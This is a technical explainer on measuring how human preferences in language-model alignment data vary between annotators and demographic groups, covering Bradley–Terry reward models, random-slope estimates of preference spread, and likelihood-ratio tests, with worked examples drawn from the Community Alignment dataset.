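# Measuring How Human Preferences Differ Between Annotators and Demographic Groups in Alignment Data

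## Preference data, response features and the meanings of "subjective"

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from a language model a person liked better. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use these data to train it to give answers that people want, a step called alignment. People often disagree about which answer is better, and researchers have begun to measure how large the disagreement is, which properties of an answer it concerns, and whether preferences differ by characteristics such as country, age, gender, education or politics. One model can serve everyone if nearly everyone wants the same thing from a chatbot, but otherwise someone has to decide whose preferences to follow or build a model that adapts to its users.

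### From comparisons to a reward model

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes each record in a preference dataset as a prompt, two responses A and B, and a label for the one the annotator chose. An annotator is a person who makes these choices, called comparisons, often for pay. Someone writes the prompt, and a language model usually writes the responses. What we can learn about people from the data depends as much on the prompt and responses as on the annotator's choice.

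In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives any response a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

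$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers then tune the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much.

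The formula doesn't account for who made each choice. Suppose that 70% of the choices between a bulleted answer and a prose answer go to the bullets. Every annotator might lean mildly toward bullets and pick them seven times in ten, or 70% of annotators might always pick bullets while 30% always pick prose. The fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in both cases, so both populations produce the same reward model and the same chatbot. That is a poor result for the 30% who never want bullets, and the scores don't show that this group exists. Halpern and colleagues say the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) breaks this assumption into three parts, any of which can fail separately: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when people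 disagree.

Pooling is also a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda score, which is a response's average probability of beating each of its rivals. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival with 60% of annotators, so its score is 0.6. Y beats X with only 40% but beats Z with everyone, so its score is 0.7. Y therefore gets the highest reward even though most annotators prefer X to Y. Some developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before training, and under that procedure the same preferences put X first. The choice of procedure hardly matters when annotators all agree, so it is useful to know how much they disagree before training on the data.

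### One slope, in odds and win rates

A reward model predicts choices without explaining them. To find out what people disagree about, researchers describe responses by their features, a feature being any describable way in which two responses differ, such as prose instead of a bulleted list. Movva and colleagues estimate the pull of each feature with a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma x)$$

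Here y is 1 if the annotator chose response A. The variable z measures how much more of the feature is in A than in B, and it is negative when B has more. The variable x is the difference in word count. People tend to favour longer answers, so leaving x out would mix the effect of length into the estimated effect of any feature that usually comes with length. The intercept α captures any general lean toward the response labelled A, and it should be close to zero because Movva and colleagues shuffle the labels at random. They also rescale z and x so that one unit is one standard deviation.

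The slope β is the change in the log-odds of a response being chosen when the feature rises by one standard deviation. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the Community Alignment dataset, the average slope for prose instead of lists is −0.37, so one standard deviation more prose multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by e^(−0.37), or about 0.69. If the response had a 50% chance of being chosen (odds of 1), its odds fall to 0.69 and its chance falls to 41%. If it had an 80% chance (odds of 4), its odds fall to 2.76 and its chance falls to 73%. The same multiplier therefore lowers the probability by nine percentage points in the first case and seven in the second.

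(Movva and colleagues write that a one-unit rise multiplies the *log-odds* by exp(β). This is a slip. Two evenly matched responses have log-odds of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so on that wording no feature could ever tip an even contest. Their formula is correct.)

They also report the change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. It is the average difference in the predicted chance of being chosen between responses that have more of the feature than their rival and responses that have less, at equal length. For prose instead of lists it is −48 percentage points. This is much larger than the nine-point drop because that drop is for a change of one standard deviation in z, and swapping a list for prose changes z by several. The feature is present in only 16% of pairs and z is zero in all the others, so the standard deviation over the whole dataset is small compared with the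 values of z in pairs where one response is a list and the other is prose. If those values were all equal in size, each would be 2.5 standard deviations from zero (1/√0.16), and swapping the list for the prose would change z by five standard deviations. With a slope of −0.37, that lowers the win rate from about 72% to 28%, a fall of 43 or 44 points, which is close to the reported figure. A feature with a modest slope can therefore have a large effect on choices in the pairs where it appears.

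### Four things called subjectivity

The regression above gives every annotator the same β. Without that assumption, "subjective" can mean several things, which require different data.

One is disagreement on a single item, where several people see the same two responses and choose differently. Observing it requires more than one judgment per item, which few datasets have. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes an attempt to study it in PRISM, a well-known preference dataset with 1,500 participants. Each conversation in PRISM belongs to one participant, so no two people judge the same item and the amount of disagreement is undefined. Where an item does have several judgments, people can disagree for more than one reason. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguous text from text that is clear but open to several valid judgments, which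 they call polyphonic. A comment containing a reclaimed slur is ambiguous because whether it is hateful depends on who wrote it, and knowing that would settle the matter. "I hate boomers" is clear, but readers still differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Annotators also misread instructions and lose concentration, and disagreement caused by these errors calls only for better data collection.

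Individuals vary in their slopes. One person may prefer lists wherever they appear while another prefers prose, so each annotator has their own β. This variation can be detected even if no two annotators judge the same item, as long as each person makes enough comparisons and the feature recurs across prompts. Movva and colleagues use "subjective" in this sense, for a feature whose effect on the win rate differs across annotators. They measure it by the slope spread τ, the standard deviation of the slope across annotators.

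A difference between groups means that the average slope in one group, such as Indian annotators, differs from the common slope by some group offset δ. It is easy to confuse this with individual variation, but neither implies the other. If half the people in every country loved lists and the other half hated them, individuals would vary enormously but countries would not differ. Or one group could have an average slope of −0.30 and another −0.45, with every member close to the group's average. The groups would then differ, but nobody in either would want prose. A preference can therefore "vary by gender" even if men and women prefer the same response nearly every time.

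The last meaning is inconsistency in one person over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days to judge the same response pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, a small sample from one kind of task. Someone who picks a particular response with probability 0.8 every time they see the pair would agree with themselves at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The logistic model can represent such a person because σ returns a probability, so their slope can stay the same even when their individual choices change.

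Inconsistent choices can also look like disagreement. If two people have identical preferences and each chooses their shared favourite with probability 0.8, they will disagree on 32% of pairs, though none of that disagreement reflects a difference in taste. An even split among ten annotators on one item is equally weak evidence, since it could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from ten people who found the responses equally good and picked one at random. Slopes help distinguish these cases because random flips tend to cancel over many comparisons from the same person, while a real leaning accumulates.

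### Community Alignment and its deliberately varied responses

Much of the evidence on individual and group slopes comes from Community Alignment, a dataset built to study such differences and described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of them are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations. PRISM's median is 19 comparisons per annotator, which leaves little data for estimating an individual's slope.

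At each turn of a conversation, the annotator saw four responses and chose a favourite. Some opening prompts came from a fixed list, so at least ten annotators saw each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators wrote the other opening prompts themselves. The instructions told them to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value. This is unusual, since many preference datasets ask workers to apply somebody else's rubric, and disagreement under a rubric means something different from disagreement in taste. Zhang and colleagues also included attention tests in the training phase, in which only one of the four responses was relevant, and removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks.

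Annotators reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. The sample is broad by the standards of the field but unbalanced. In India, 69% of annotators were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software, and some needed help over video calls. Education was the hardest trait to balance, with only about 8% of American annotators having no schooling beyond secondary school. Everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people that comes close to national targets on age, gender and ethnicity, but they warn against treating even this subset as fully representative.

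Movva and colleagues restricted their analysis to English prompts so that they could check the results by eye, which discarded most of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues had assigned their French, Italian and Brazilian annotators to work in their own languages, and their Indian annotators to work in Hindi or English. The remaining English data should therefore come mostly from the United States and India, and a "country" difference in it is probably mostly a difference between those two.

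Community Alignment differs from other preference datasets most in the source of its responses. Researchers usually sample several responses independently from one model, and these tend to resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotations cannot show who prefers which kind, however many are collected.

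In the regression, if paired responses never differ on a feature, z is zero in every pair, so βz is always zero and the recorded choices fit every value of β equally well. If the responses differ on the feature in 1% of 10,000 pairs, the estimate of β depends on those 100 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They gave everyday prompts to current chat models and looked for responses that favored traditional values (religion, established ways) or what social scientists call survival values (economic and physical security). In 60 to 80% of cases, none of the four sampled responses expressed such a value. Yet many of the 15,000 people they surveyed in the same five countries preferred such responses. Sampling from more models didn't fix the problem, because the models resemble each other too.

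Their remedy is negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in the set makes similar responses less likely to be included. The technique is simple. A single model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, writes the responses all at once and is instructed that they should "represent diverse values". On the first turn, it writes three of the four responses this way, and the fourth is an ordinary response. On later turns, it writes all four this way.

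To test whether this helps, Zhang and colleagues took the PRISM prompts, generated candidate responses in different ways, and had a language model judge choose whichever response better fitted a given value. They then trained models on those choices and had the same judge compare each trained model with its original. For traditional values, one small Llama model won 49% of these comparisons after training on independently sampled responses from a single model, so it was no better than the original. It won 56% after training on PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models, and 81% after training on negatively correlated responses. The judge's preferences and typical errors were the same in all three conditions, so the difference must come from the responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain how far the benefit extends to preferences outside the four values they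 tested.

Deliberately varying the responses can introduce values that have nothing to do with the user's request. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one candidate response said that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices and suggested renting or thrift shopping. The annotator chose the other response. Movva and colleagues found that, across the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. They think the likelier explanation is that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since no more than about a fifth of the annotators in any of the five countries place themselves on the political right. Movva and colleagues caution that their slopes show which properties are associated with being chosen, and that these properties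 need not be the cause. This caution is especially important for features about values in Community Alignment, because their slopes may partly measure how people react to values they didn't ask about.

### How *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds its features

Movva and colleagues extract response features automatically, starting from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 in this case) that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A. The result encodes how the responses differ, but in a form people can't read.

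They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network trained to reconstruct each input as accurately as it can from a few components of a fixed set. Movva and colleagues use a set of 32 features and let about four be active for an average pair, reasoning that two responses usually differ in only a handful of ways. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. Larger sets mostly produced near-duplicate features and did not predict choices any better.

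At this stage a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and ask what distinguishes the responses. They repeat this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. To check the descriptions' fidelity, a second language model reads 300 pairs that weren't used for naming and marks which response, if either, fits each description better. The researchers correlate these marks with the feature's actual values, keep the best description, and drop the feature if the correlation could plausibly be due to chance. Because some of the 32 features would pass by chance, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

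In Community Alignment, 31 of the 32 features passed, and 29 of those predicted which response people chose. But with 300 pairs, passing requires a correlation of only about 0.18, and the average over seven datasets was 0.33. A description like "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" is therefore best read as a good label for the feature's strongest cases. Many annotators also wrote down why they chose as they did, and these explanations, which the method never used, give the labels some support. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, a language model matched 60.4% to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly drawn inactive features.

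Most earlier studies fixed a list of features in advance, such as politeness or humour, and measured whether people preferred them, so they could not find preferences for features outside the list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) also does without a list. It uses a language model to propose principles that explain people's recorded choices and keeps those that help to reconstruct the choices, whereas the sparse autoencoder is not given the choices.

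This is an advantage for studying disagreement. A feature that half the annotators love and the other half hate has an average slope near zero, so it doesn't help predict pooled choices. A method that selects features by how well they predict those choices will tend to drop it, even though it may be the most divisive feature in the data.

The 31 sparse features still leave much unexplained. AUC, a standard score for such predictions, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ordering of the cases. On Community Alignment, the features reach 0.687 and a reward model trained on the full text reaches 0.769, so the features achieve about 70% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. People may well disagree about whatever the features miss, and the slopes on named features cannot measure that disagreement.

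## Variation between individual annotators: the random-slope measure

The pooled regression has a single slope β for everyone. To measure how far individual annotators depart from it, Movva and colleagues fit a model to Community Alignment in which each annotator *a* has a slope of their own:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a z + \gamma x), \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

The left-hand formula is the pooled regression with β_a in place of β. In the right-hand formula, the slopes follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ, the slope spread. Statisticians call this a random-slopes model because it treats the annotators, and therefore their slopes, as a random sample from a larger population. About two-thirds of annotators have slopes within one τ of the mean, and about 95% within two. If τ were zero, everyone would have the same taste for the feature, and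 any disagreement between two people would have some other cause.

Movva and colleagues cite research on toxic language as their precedent. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 173 people rate how offensive and how racist 571 online posts were, with six people rating each post, and asked the raters about their politics and beliefs. Their model gave each rater a personal intercept, which represents how severe that person is in general. It had no personal slopes, but the results show why they might be useful. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive. They also tended to find posts in African American English more offensive, though the second result fell just short of significance. A rater who was merely lenient would have given both kinds of post lower scores. These raters seem to differ in how they react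 to a property of the text, which a slope can represent but an intercept can't. A personal intercept would be even less informative in preference data, because the labels A and B are shuffled.

### Separating differences in taste from sampling error

Running the regression separately for each annotator and taking the standard deviation of the slopes overestimates τ. Each slope is estimated from a limited number of choices, so the estimates would vary even if every annotator had the same taste. When the choices are fairly even, the standard error of a slope is roughly 2/√n for n comparisons. That is about 0.14 for someone with 200 comparisons, 0.20 for someone with 100, and 0.46 for someone with 19, the median in PRISM. An error of 0.46 is larger than any real difference that Movva and colleagues found.

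Medical researchers have the same problem when they pool clinical trials. Each trial gives an estimate of a drug's effect, with some error, and the researchers want to know how much the true effect varies between trials. *Meta-analysis using individual participant data* (Burke, Ensor and Riley, 2016) describes two approaches. The one-stage approach fits a single model to the patients from all the trials. The two-stage approach analyses each trial separately and then combines the estimates. Movva and colleagues take the two-stage approach, with annotators in place of trials.

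In the first stage, they fit a logistic regression to each annotator's choices, which yields an estimated slope b_a and its standard error s_a. (Separate regressions also let the intercept and the effect of length differ from person to person, although the formula above has everyone sharing them.) In the second stage, they treat the estimated slopes as scattered around β for two reasons at once, real differences in taste and sampling error:

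$$b_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2 + s_a^2)$$

The variance of the estimated slopes is the sum of τ² and the sampling variance, so we can find τ² by subtraction. Suppose four annotators have estimated slopes of −1.0, −0.5, −0.3 and +0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The mean is −0.4, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.74. Dividing by three, one less than the number of annotators, gives a variance of 0.247. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.2², or 0.04, leaves 0.207, so τ is about 0.45, slightly less than the raw standard deviation of 0.50.

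The correction matters much more when annotators hardly differ. If the true τ is 0.07 and the standard errors are 0.15, the raw slopes will have a standard deviation of about 0.17, and more than four-fifths of their variance will be noise. Without the subtraction, the estimated spread would be more than twice the true one.

Simple subtraction doesn't work for actual annotators because their standard errors are unequal, so Movva and colleagues use two standard methods. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the τ that makes the estimated slopes most probable, after accounting for β being estimated from the same data. The Paule–Mandel method adjusts τ until the slopes' squared distances from the mean, each divided by τ² + s_a², add up to the number of annotators minus one, which is the average value of that sum when τ is correct. Both methods give 0.45 in the example above because its four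 standard errors are equal.

*Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis* (2015) reviews 16 such methods and favours Paule–Mandel for yes-or-no outcomes and either Paule–Mandel or REML for continuous ones. An annotator's choice between two responses is a yes-or-no outcome, so Paule–Mandel is perhaps the safer option here. It also doesn't require the slopes to follow a bell curve, as *Paule-Mandel estimators for network meta-analysis with random inconsistency effects* points out, whereas REML formally does.

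### The spread of slopes in Community Alignment

The preference for prose over lists varies by far the most between annotators, with a mean slope of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42. Two-thirds of annotators should have slopes between −0.79 and +0.05. Assuming, as before, that z is about 2.5 in size whenever the feature is present, an annotator at the bottom of that range picks prose over a list of the same length about 12% of the time, and one at the top picks it 53% of the time. About one annotator in forty is more than two τ above the mean and chooses prose at least three times in four.

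Three features tie for second place with a τ of 0.22. One is answering a request such as "write me a letter" in plain prose, without an outline or a formal template. Another is giving practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical or philosophical critique. The third is emphasizing sustainability. The smallest τ is 0.07, for avoiding the subject of food and for recommending outdoor activities.

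Because the slopes are per standard deviation, β and τ are both small for rare features. We can correct for this by dividing τ by the square root of the share of pairs in which the feature is present. This gives about 1.05 for prose instead of lists (present in 16% of pairs), 0.70 for the letter template (10%) and 0.26 for food (7%). Prose still has the largest value, but it is now one and a half times that of the letter template instead of nearly double.

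Movva and colleagues checked the estimates for all 31 features in the dataset, using annotators with at least 200 annotations. REML and Paule–Mandel ranked the features almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The researchers also split the annotators at random into two halves and estimated every τ in each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. Half a sample gives noisier estimates than a whole one, and correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of about 0.87 for the full set of annotators. The order of the features therefore depends little on which annotators were sampled.

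The sizes of the τ values are less certain than their order. If the first stage made every standard error too small, the second stage would subtract too little and τ would be too large in both halves, with the rankings unchanged. This could happen if a person's choices within one conversation are not independent. *Individual participant data meta-analysis of intervention studies with time-to-event outcomes* recommends giving a confidence interval with any such estimate, because the uncertainty can be considerable whichever method is used. Movva and colleagues' table of τ values has no confidence intervals. With 300 annotators and standard errors of 0.15, each τ would have a standard error of roughly 0.02. On those numbers, the gap between 0.42 and 0.22 is far too large to be chance, but the gaps between 0.22 and 0.21 and between 0.07 and 0.08 could easily be chance.

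### How many people lean the other way

A developer may care less about how widely the slopes spread than about how many people want the opposite of what most want. The fitted bell curve provides an estimate. The annotators who lean the other way are those on the far side of zero from the mean, and zero is |β|/τ standard deviations away from the mean. The minority share is therefore

$$\text{minority share} = \Phi(-|\beta|/\tau)$$

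where Φ(t) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. For prose instead of lists, |β|/τ is 0.37/0.42, or 0.88, and Φ(−0.88) is 0.19. Movva and colleagues report that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Their published β and τ have only two decimal places, and rounding could explain the difference.

Avoiding an economic or financial framing is among the five least subjective features by τ, with a β of 0.07 and a τ of 0.08. Its ratio is 0.875, so its minority share is 19%, the same as for lists, although τ is five times as large for lists. The largest minority share among the ten features with published slopes is about 40%, for a focus on emotions and psychological well-being (β = −0.02, τ = 0.08). Its mean is so close to zero that even a small spread leaves many people on both sides.

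Practical suggestions, by contrast, have one of the largest spreads, but with a β of 0.39 and a τ of 0.22, only 4% of annotators should lean against them. A person one τ below the mean picks the more practical response about 59% of the time, and a person one τ above picks it about 78% of the time. Annotators therefore differ mostly in how strongly they prefer practical suggestions to philosophical critique.

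Neither number is enough alone, because the minority share doesn't measure how strongly people lean. Under the fitted curve, the annotators who favour prose have an average slope of +0.23, and someone with that slope picks prose over a list 64% of the time. The annotators who favour an economic framing have an average slope of only 0.04 in that direction, so they choose the economic response 54% of the time, even after allowing for the feature's rarity. A chatbot that always wrote lists would therefore regularly disappoint the first group, but never mentioning money would make little difference to the second.

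(Rarity accounts for part of the small slope on economic framing. In the pairs where it does come up, avoiding it raises the win rate by 14 percentage points on average, which is a real effect. But it comes up in only one pair in fourteen.)

### Contested, consensus and weak preferences

Together, β and τ sort preferences into three kinds. A preference is weak if both are small, because few people on either side react strongly enough for it to change many of their choices. If at least one is large, the preference is either contested or consensus, depending on the minority share. In a contested preference, many annotators lean in opposite directions, strongly enough to affect their choices. In a consensus preference, nearly all annotators lean the same way, though some may lean much further than others.

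The table applies this to six features. Its fifth column gives the chance that a person with the minority's average slope picks the response the minority favours, when the feature is present and the responses are equally long. For the average annotator, the same conversion from slopes to win rates gives results within five percentage points of the win-rate changes that Movva and colleagues report for these features.

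| Feature | β | τ | Minority share | Minority picks its side | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% | 64% | Contested |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% | 59% | Consensus, borderline |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% | 57% | Consensus |
| Practical suggestions, no philosophical critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% | 55% | Consensus |
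| No economic or financial framing | 0.07 | 0.08 | 19% | 54% | Weak |
| Focus on emotions and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% | 55% | Weak |

The ten features with published slopes divide clearly into weak and strong, since five have an average slope of at least 0.25 in absolute value and the other five have one of at most 0.07. The line between contested and consensus is more arbitrary. With a cut-off of 15%, the only contested feature is prose instead of lists, while a cut-off of 12% would add the letter template. Both features concern formatting, and some people may simply dislike structured text. Movva and colleagues estimate each feature's slope in a separate regression, so a single taste can affect both slopes.

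The other 21 features could include contested preferences too. Movva and colleagues list the five features with the largest τ and the five with the smallest, so the rest must have a τ between 0.08 and 0.21. One of them is "advocates minimalist, budget-friendly traditional choices", which has no effect on the win rate on average. With a mean slope near zero, about half of annotators should lean each way. If its τ is 0.21, a typical person on either side picks their favoured response 61% of the time, close to the prose minority's 64%. If its τ is 0.08, the figure is 54% and the preference is weak. This feature would be worth checking, because ranking features by τ alone can miss a preference that splits annotators evenly.

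### What the measure needs and assumes

The measure first requires many comparisons from each person, especially comparisons in which the feature appears. An annotator who makes 200 comparisons should see about 32 pairs in which one response uses prose and the other uses lists, while an annotator who makes 19 would see about three. Few preference datasets have close to 200 comparisons per annotator, and many don't record which annotator made which choice. Even in Movva and colleagues' version of Community Alignment, about half of the annotators have fewer than 100 annotations, and the researchers say the data are too sparse to estimate a person's slopes on many features at once. Their checks on τ therefore describe the more prolific annotators, whose tastes may differ from those of people who did only a few conversations.

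Annotators with very strong preferences create a problem in the first stage. For example, an annotator two τ below the mean on prose, who picks the list 95% of the time, has about a one in five chance of picking the list in all 32 relevant pairs. No finite slope then fits best, because a steeper one always fits slightly better. Software typically returns an enormous slope with an enormous standard error, so the second stage gives it almost no weight. The annotators with the strongest preferences can therefore drop out of the estimate, which would make τ too small.

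Medical researchers encounter this problem when, for example, a trial records no deaths among the patients who took the drug. *Calcium supplementation to prevent pre-eclampsia*, a plan for pooling trials in pregnancy, notes that the one-stage and two-stage approaches usually give similar answers but that the one-stage approach is preferable when events are rare. A one-stage model of the annotators would be a useful check for the same reason. It could keep the person who never chose prose, because it estimates everyone's slopes together and the bell curve keeps any one slope from becoming infinite.

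Two people's slopes can also differ because they asked for different things. Community Alignment annotators wrote many of their own prompts. Someone who asks for packing lists and travel routes will probably favour lists, and someone who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend may favour prose, even if both would make the same choices on the same prompts. The model has no term for the prompt, so this appears in the estimates as a difference between the people. Estimating τ only on the opening prompts that at least ten annotators saw would test for this, but it would leave fewer comparisons per person. Careless annotators also increase τ on any feature with a strong average slope, because someone who clicks at random has a slope of zero, which is far from that average.

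Finally, the minority share depends on the assumption of a bell curve much more than τ does. Suppose that 90% of annotators had a slope of −0.51 on prose and the other 10% had a slope of +0.89. The mean would be −0.37 and the standard deviation 0.42, the same as the published figures, but the minority would be 10% of annotators and would pick prose about nine times in ten. If instead 60% had a slope of −0.71 and 40% a slope of +0.14, the mean and standard deviation would again be the same, but the minority would be twice as large as the formula suggests and would choose prose only 59% of the time. Some annotators lean towards prose in all of these populations, and a histogram of the individual slopes would show whether they are a small group with strong preferences or a large group with mild ones.

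## The likelihood-ratio test for differences between groups

The slope spread, τ, doesn't depend on which annotators hold which preferences. If a fifth of them prefer prose to lists, τ is the same whether they are spread evenly across the population or are all older than 55. To see whether a preference varies with country, age, gender, education or politics, Movva and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test. The test compares two models of the same choices, one with a single slope for everyone and one with a separate slope for each group, and checks whether the separate slopes improve the fit by more than chance would explain.

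### Two nested models

Model 1 is the pooled regression, and Model 2 adds a group offset δ to its slope:

$$\text{Model 2:}\quad \Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + (\beta + \delta_g) z + \gamma x)$$

Here g is the annotator's group, such as an age band. If β is −0.37 and the offset for people over 55 is −0.10, then their slope is −0.47. Setting every offset to zero turns the second model into the first, so the first model is nested in the second.

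The second model has one offset too many. Adding 0.1 to β and subtracting 0.1 from every δ leaves each group's slope unchanged, so both versions fit the choices equally well. Analysts usually fix one group's offset at zero and measure the others relative to it. Five groups therefore add four parameters, and two groups add one.

Neither model includes group intercepts. Rating data would need them, because one group may rate more severely than another. In a comparison, general severity cancels out, because a severe annotator marks down both responses by the same amount. A group intercept could only represent a tendency to choose whichever response is labeled A, and shuffling the labels removes any such tendency.

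Both models also use a single γ for all groups, so they assume that every group has the same taste for length. If older annotators disliked long answers more than younger ones did, and lists tended to be longer than prose, the offsets for lists could partly reflect that difference in taste for length. Letting γ vary by group in both models would guard against this.

### From likelihood to a p-value

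The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the choices people made. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to three recorded choices. Its likelihood is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.084. With thousands of choices, the product becomes too small to work with, so statisticians add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives a log-likelihood of −2.48. Fitting a model means finding the parameters that make the log-likelihood as high as possible.

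The test statistic is twice the difference between the two best log-likelihoods:

$$W = 2(\log L_2 - \log L_1)$$

W can't be negative, because setting the second model's offsets to zero gives the first model. It will nearly always be above zero, even if the groups have identical tastes. If you split annotators into two groups by tossing a coin, one group would happen to like lists slightly more, and the second model would fit that chance difference.

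*The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* (Wilks, 1938) shows how large such accidental improvements should be. If the smaller model is true and there are many observations, W follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of extra parameters, which here is the number of groups minus one. This is also the average value of W when the groups don't differ. The p-value is the chance that a chi-squared variable with these degrees of freedom would be at least as large as the observed W.

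With two groups, W exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time and 6.63 by chance 1% of the time. With five groups, these thresholds rise to 9.49 and 13.28, because a model with four extra parameters instead of one can fit more noise.

The result is an approximation. *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* (Hogg, 1956) describes it as correct except for terms of order 1/√n, so the error shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The MIT lecture notes *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses* (2015) assume that the observations are independent, but comparisons by the same annotator generally are not.

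Movva and colleagues cite a later and more general treatment, Vuong's *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (1989), which also covers models that aren't nested and cases in which both models are wrong. In general, the statistic then follows either a normal distribution or a weighted sum of chi-squared distributions. For nested models, it follows the weighted sum. If the weight in a two-group test were 2 instead of 1, W would have to be twice as large to reach the same p-value. The weights matter here because neither of the models above is quite right. Both give everyone in a group the same slope, although individuals clearly vary. Movva and colleagues say only that they test whether the second model fits better after accounting for its extra parameters, which sounds like the plain chi-squared version.

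### A worked example

Suppose two groups each make 1,000 comparisons in which the two responses are equally long and exactly one has a certain feature. The first group chooses the response with the feature 560 times (56%) and the second chooses it 500 times (50%). Let z be 1 if response A has the feature and −1 if response B has it, so that the slope is the log-odds of choosing the response with the feature.

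Model 1 has to use one probability for everyone. The best one is the overall rate, 1,060 out of 2,000 or 53%, which corresponds to a slope of 0.12. Its log-likelihood is

$$\log L_1 = 1060 \ln 0.53 + 940 \ln 0.47 = -1382.692$$

Model 2 can use 56% for the first group and 50% for the second, or slopes of 0.24 and 0:

$$\log L_2 = 560 \ln 0.56 + 440 \ln 0.44 + 1000 \ln 0.50 = -1379.077$$

The difference is 3.615, so W is 7.23. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.007. If the groups had the same taste, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 140 tries. (If the same W came from a comparison of five groups, the p-value would be 0.12, and nobody would take much notice.)

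If this were the only feature tested, it would be reasonable to conclude from a p-value of 0.007 that the groups differ. But testing 31 features makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/31, or about 0.0016, so 0.007 is no longer significant. With 1,000 comparisons per group, the gap would need to be about seven percentage points to meet the corrected threshold.

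If each group had 10,000 comparisons and the percentages stayed the same, every term in the log-likelihoods would be ten times as large, so W would be 72.3 and the p-value about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The difference between the groups would be the same, and knowing someone's group would be no more useful for predicting their choices. In both datasets, adding the group offset raises the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the recorded choices from 50.09% to 50.18%.

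A p-value therefore depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so it is not an effect size. With enough data, any gap will be statistically significant. At 100,000 comparisons per group, a gap of 0.7 percentage points would meet the corrected threshold.

The result also depends on how the data are divided between groups. Suppose the total is still 2,000 comparisons, but 1,900 come from a group that chooses the feature 50% of the time and only 100 come from a group that chooses it 56% of the time. W falls to about 1.4 and the p-value rises to 0.24. A trait can therefore appear to make no difference simply because one of its groups is very small.

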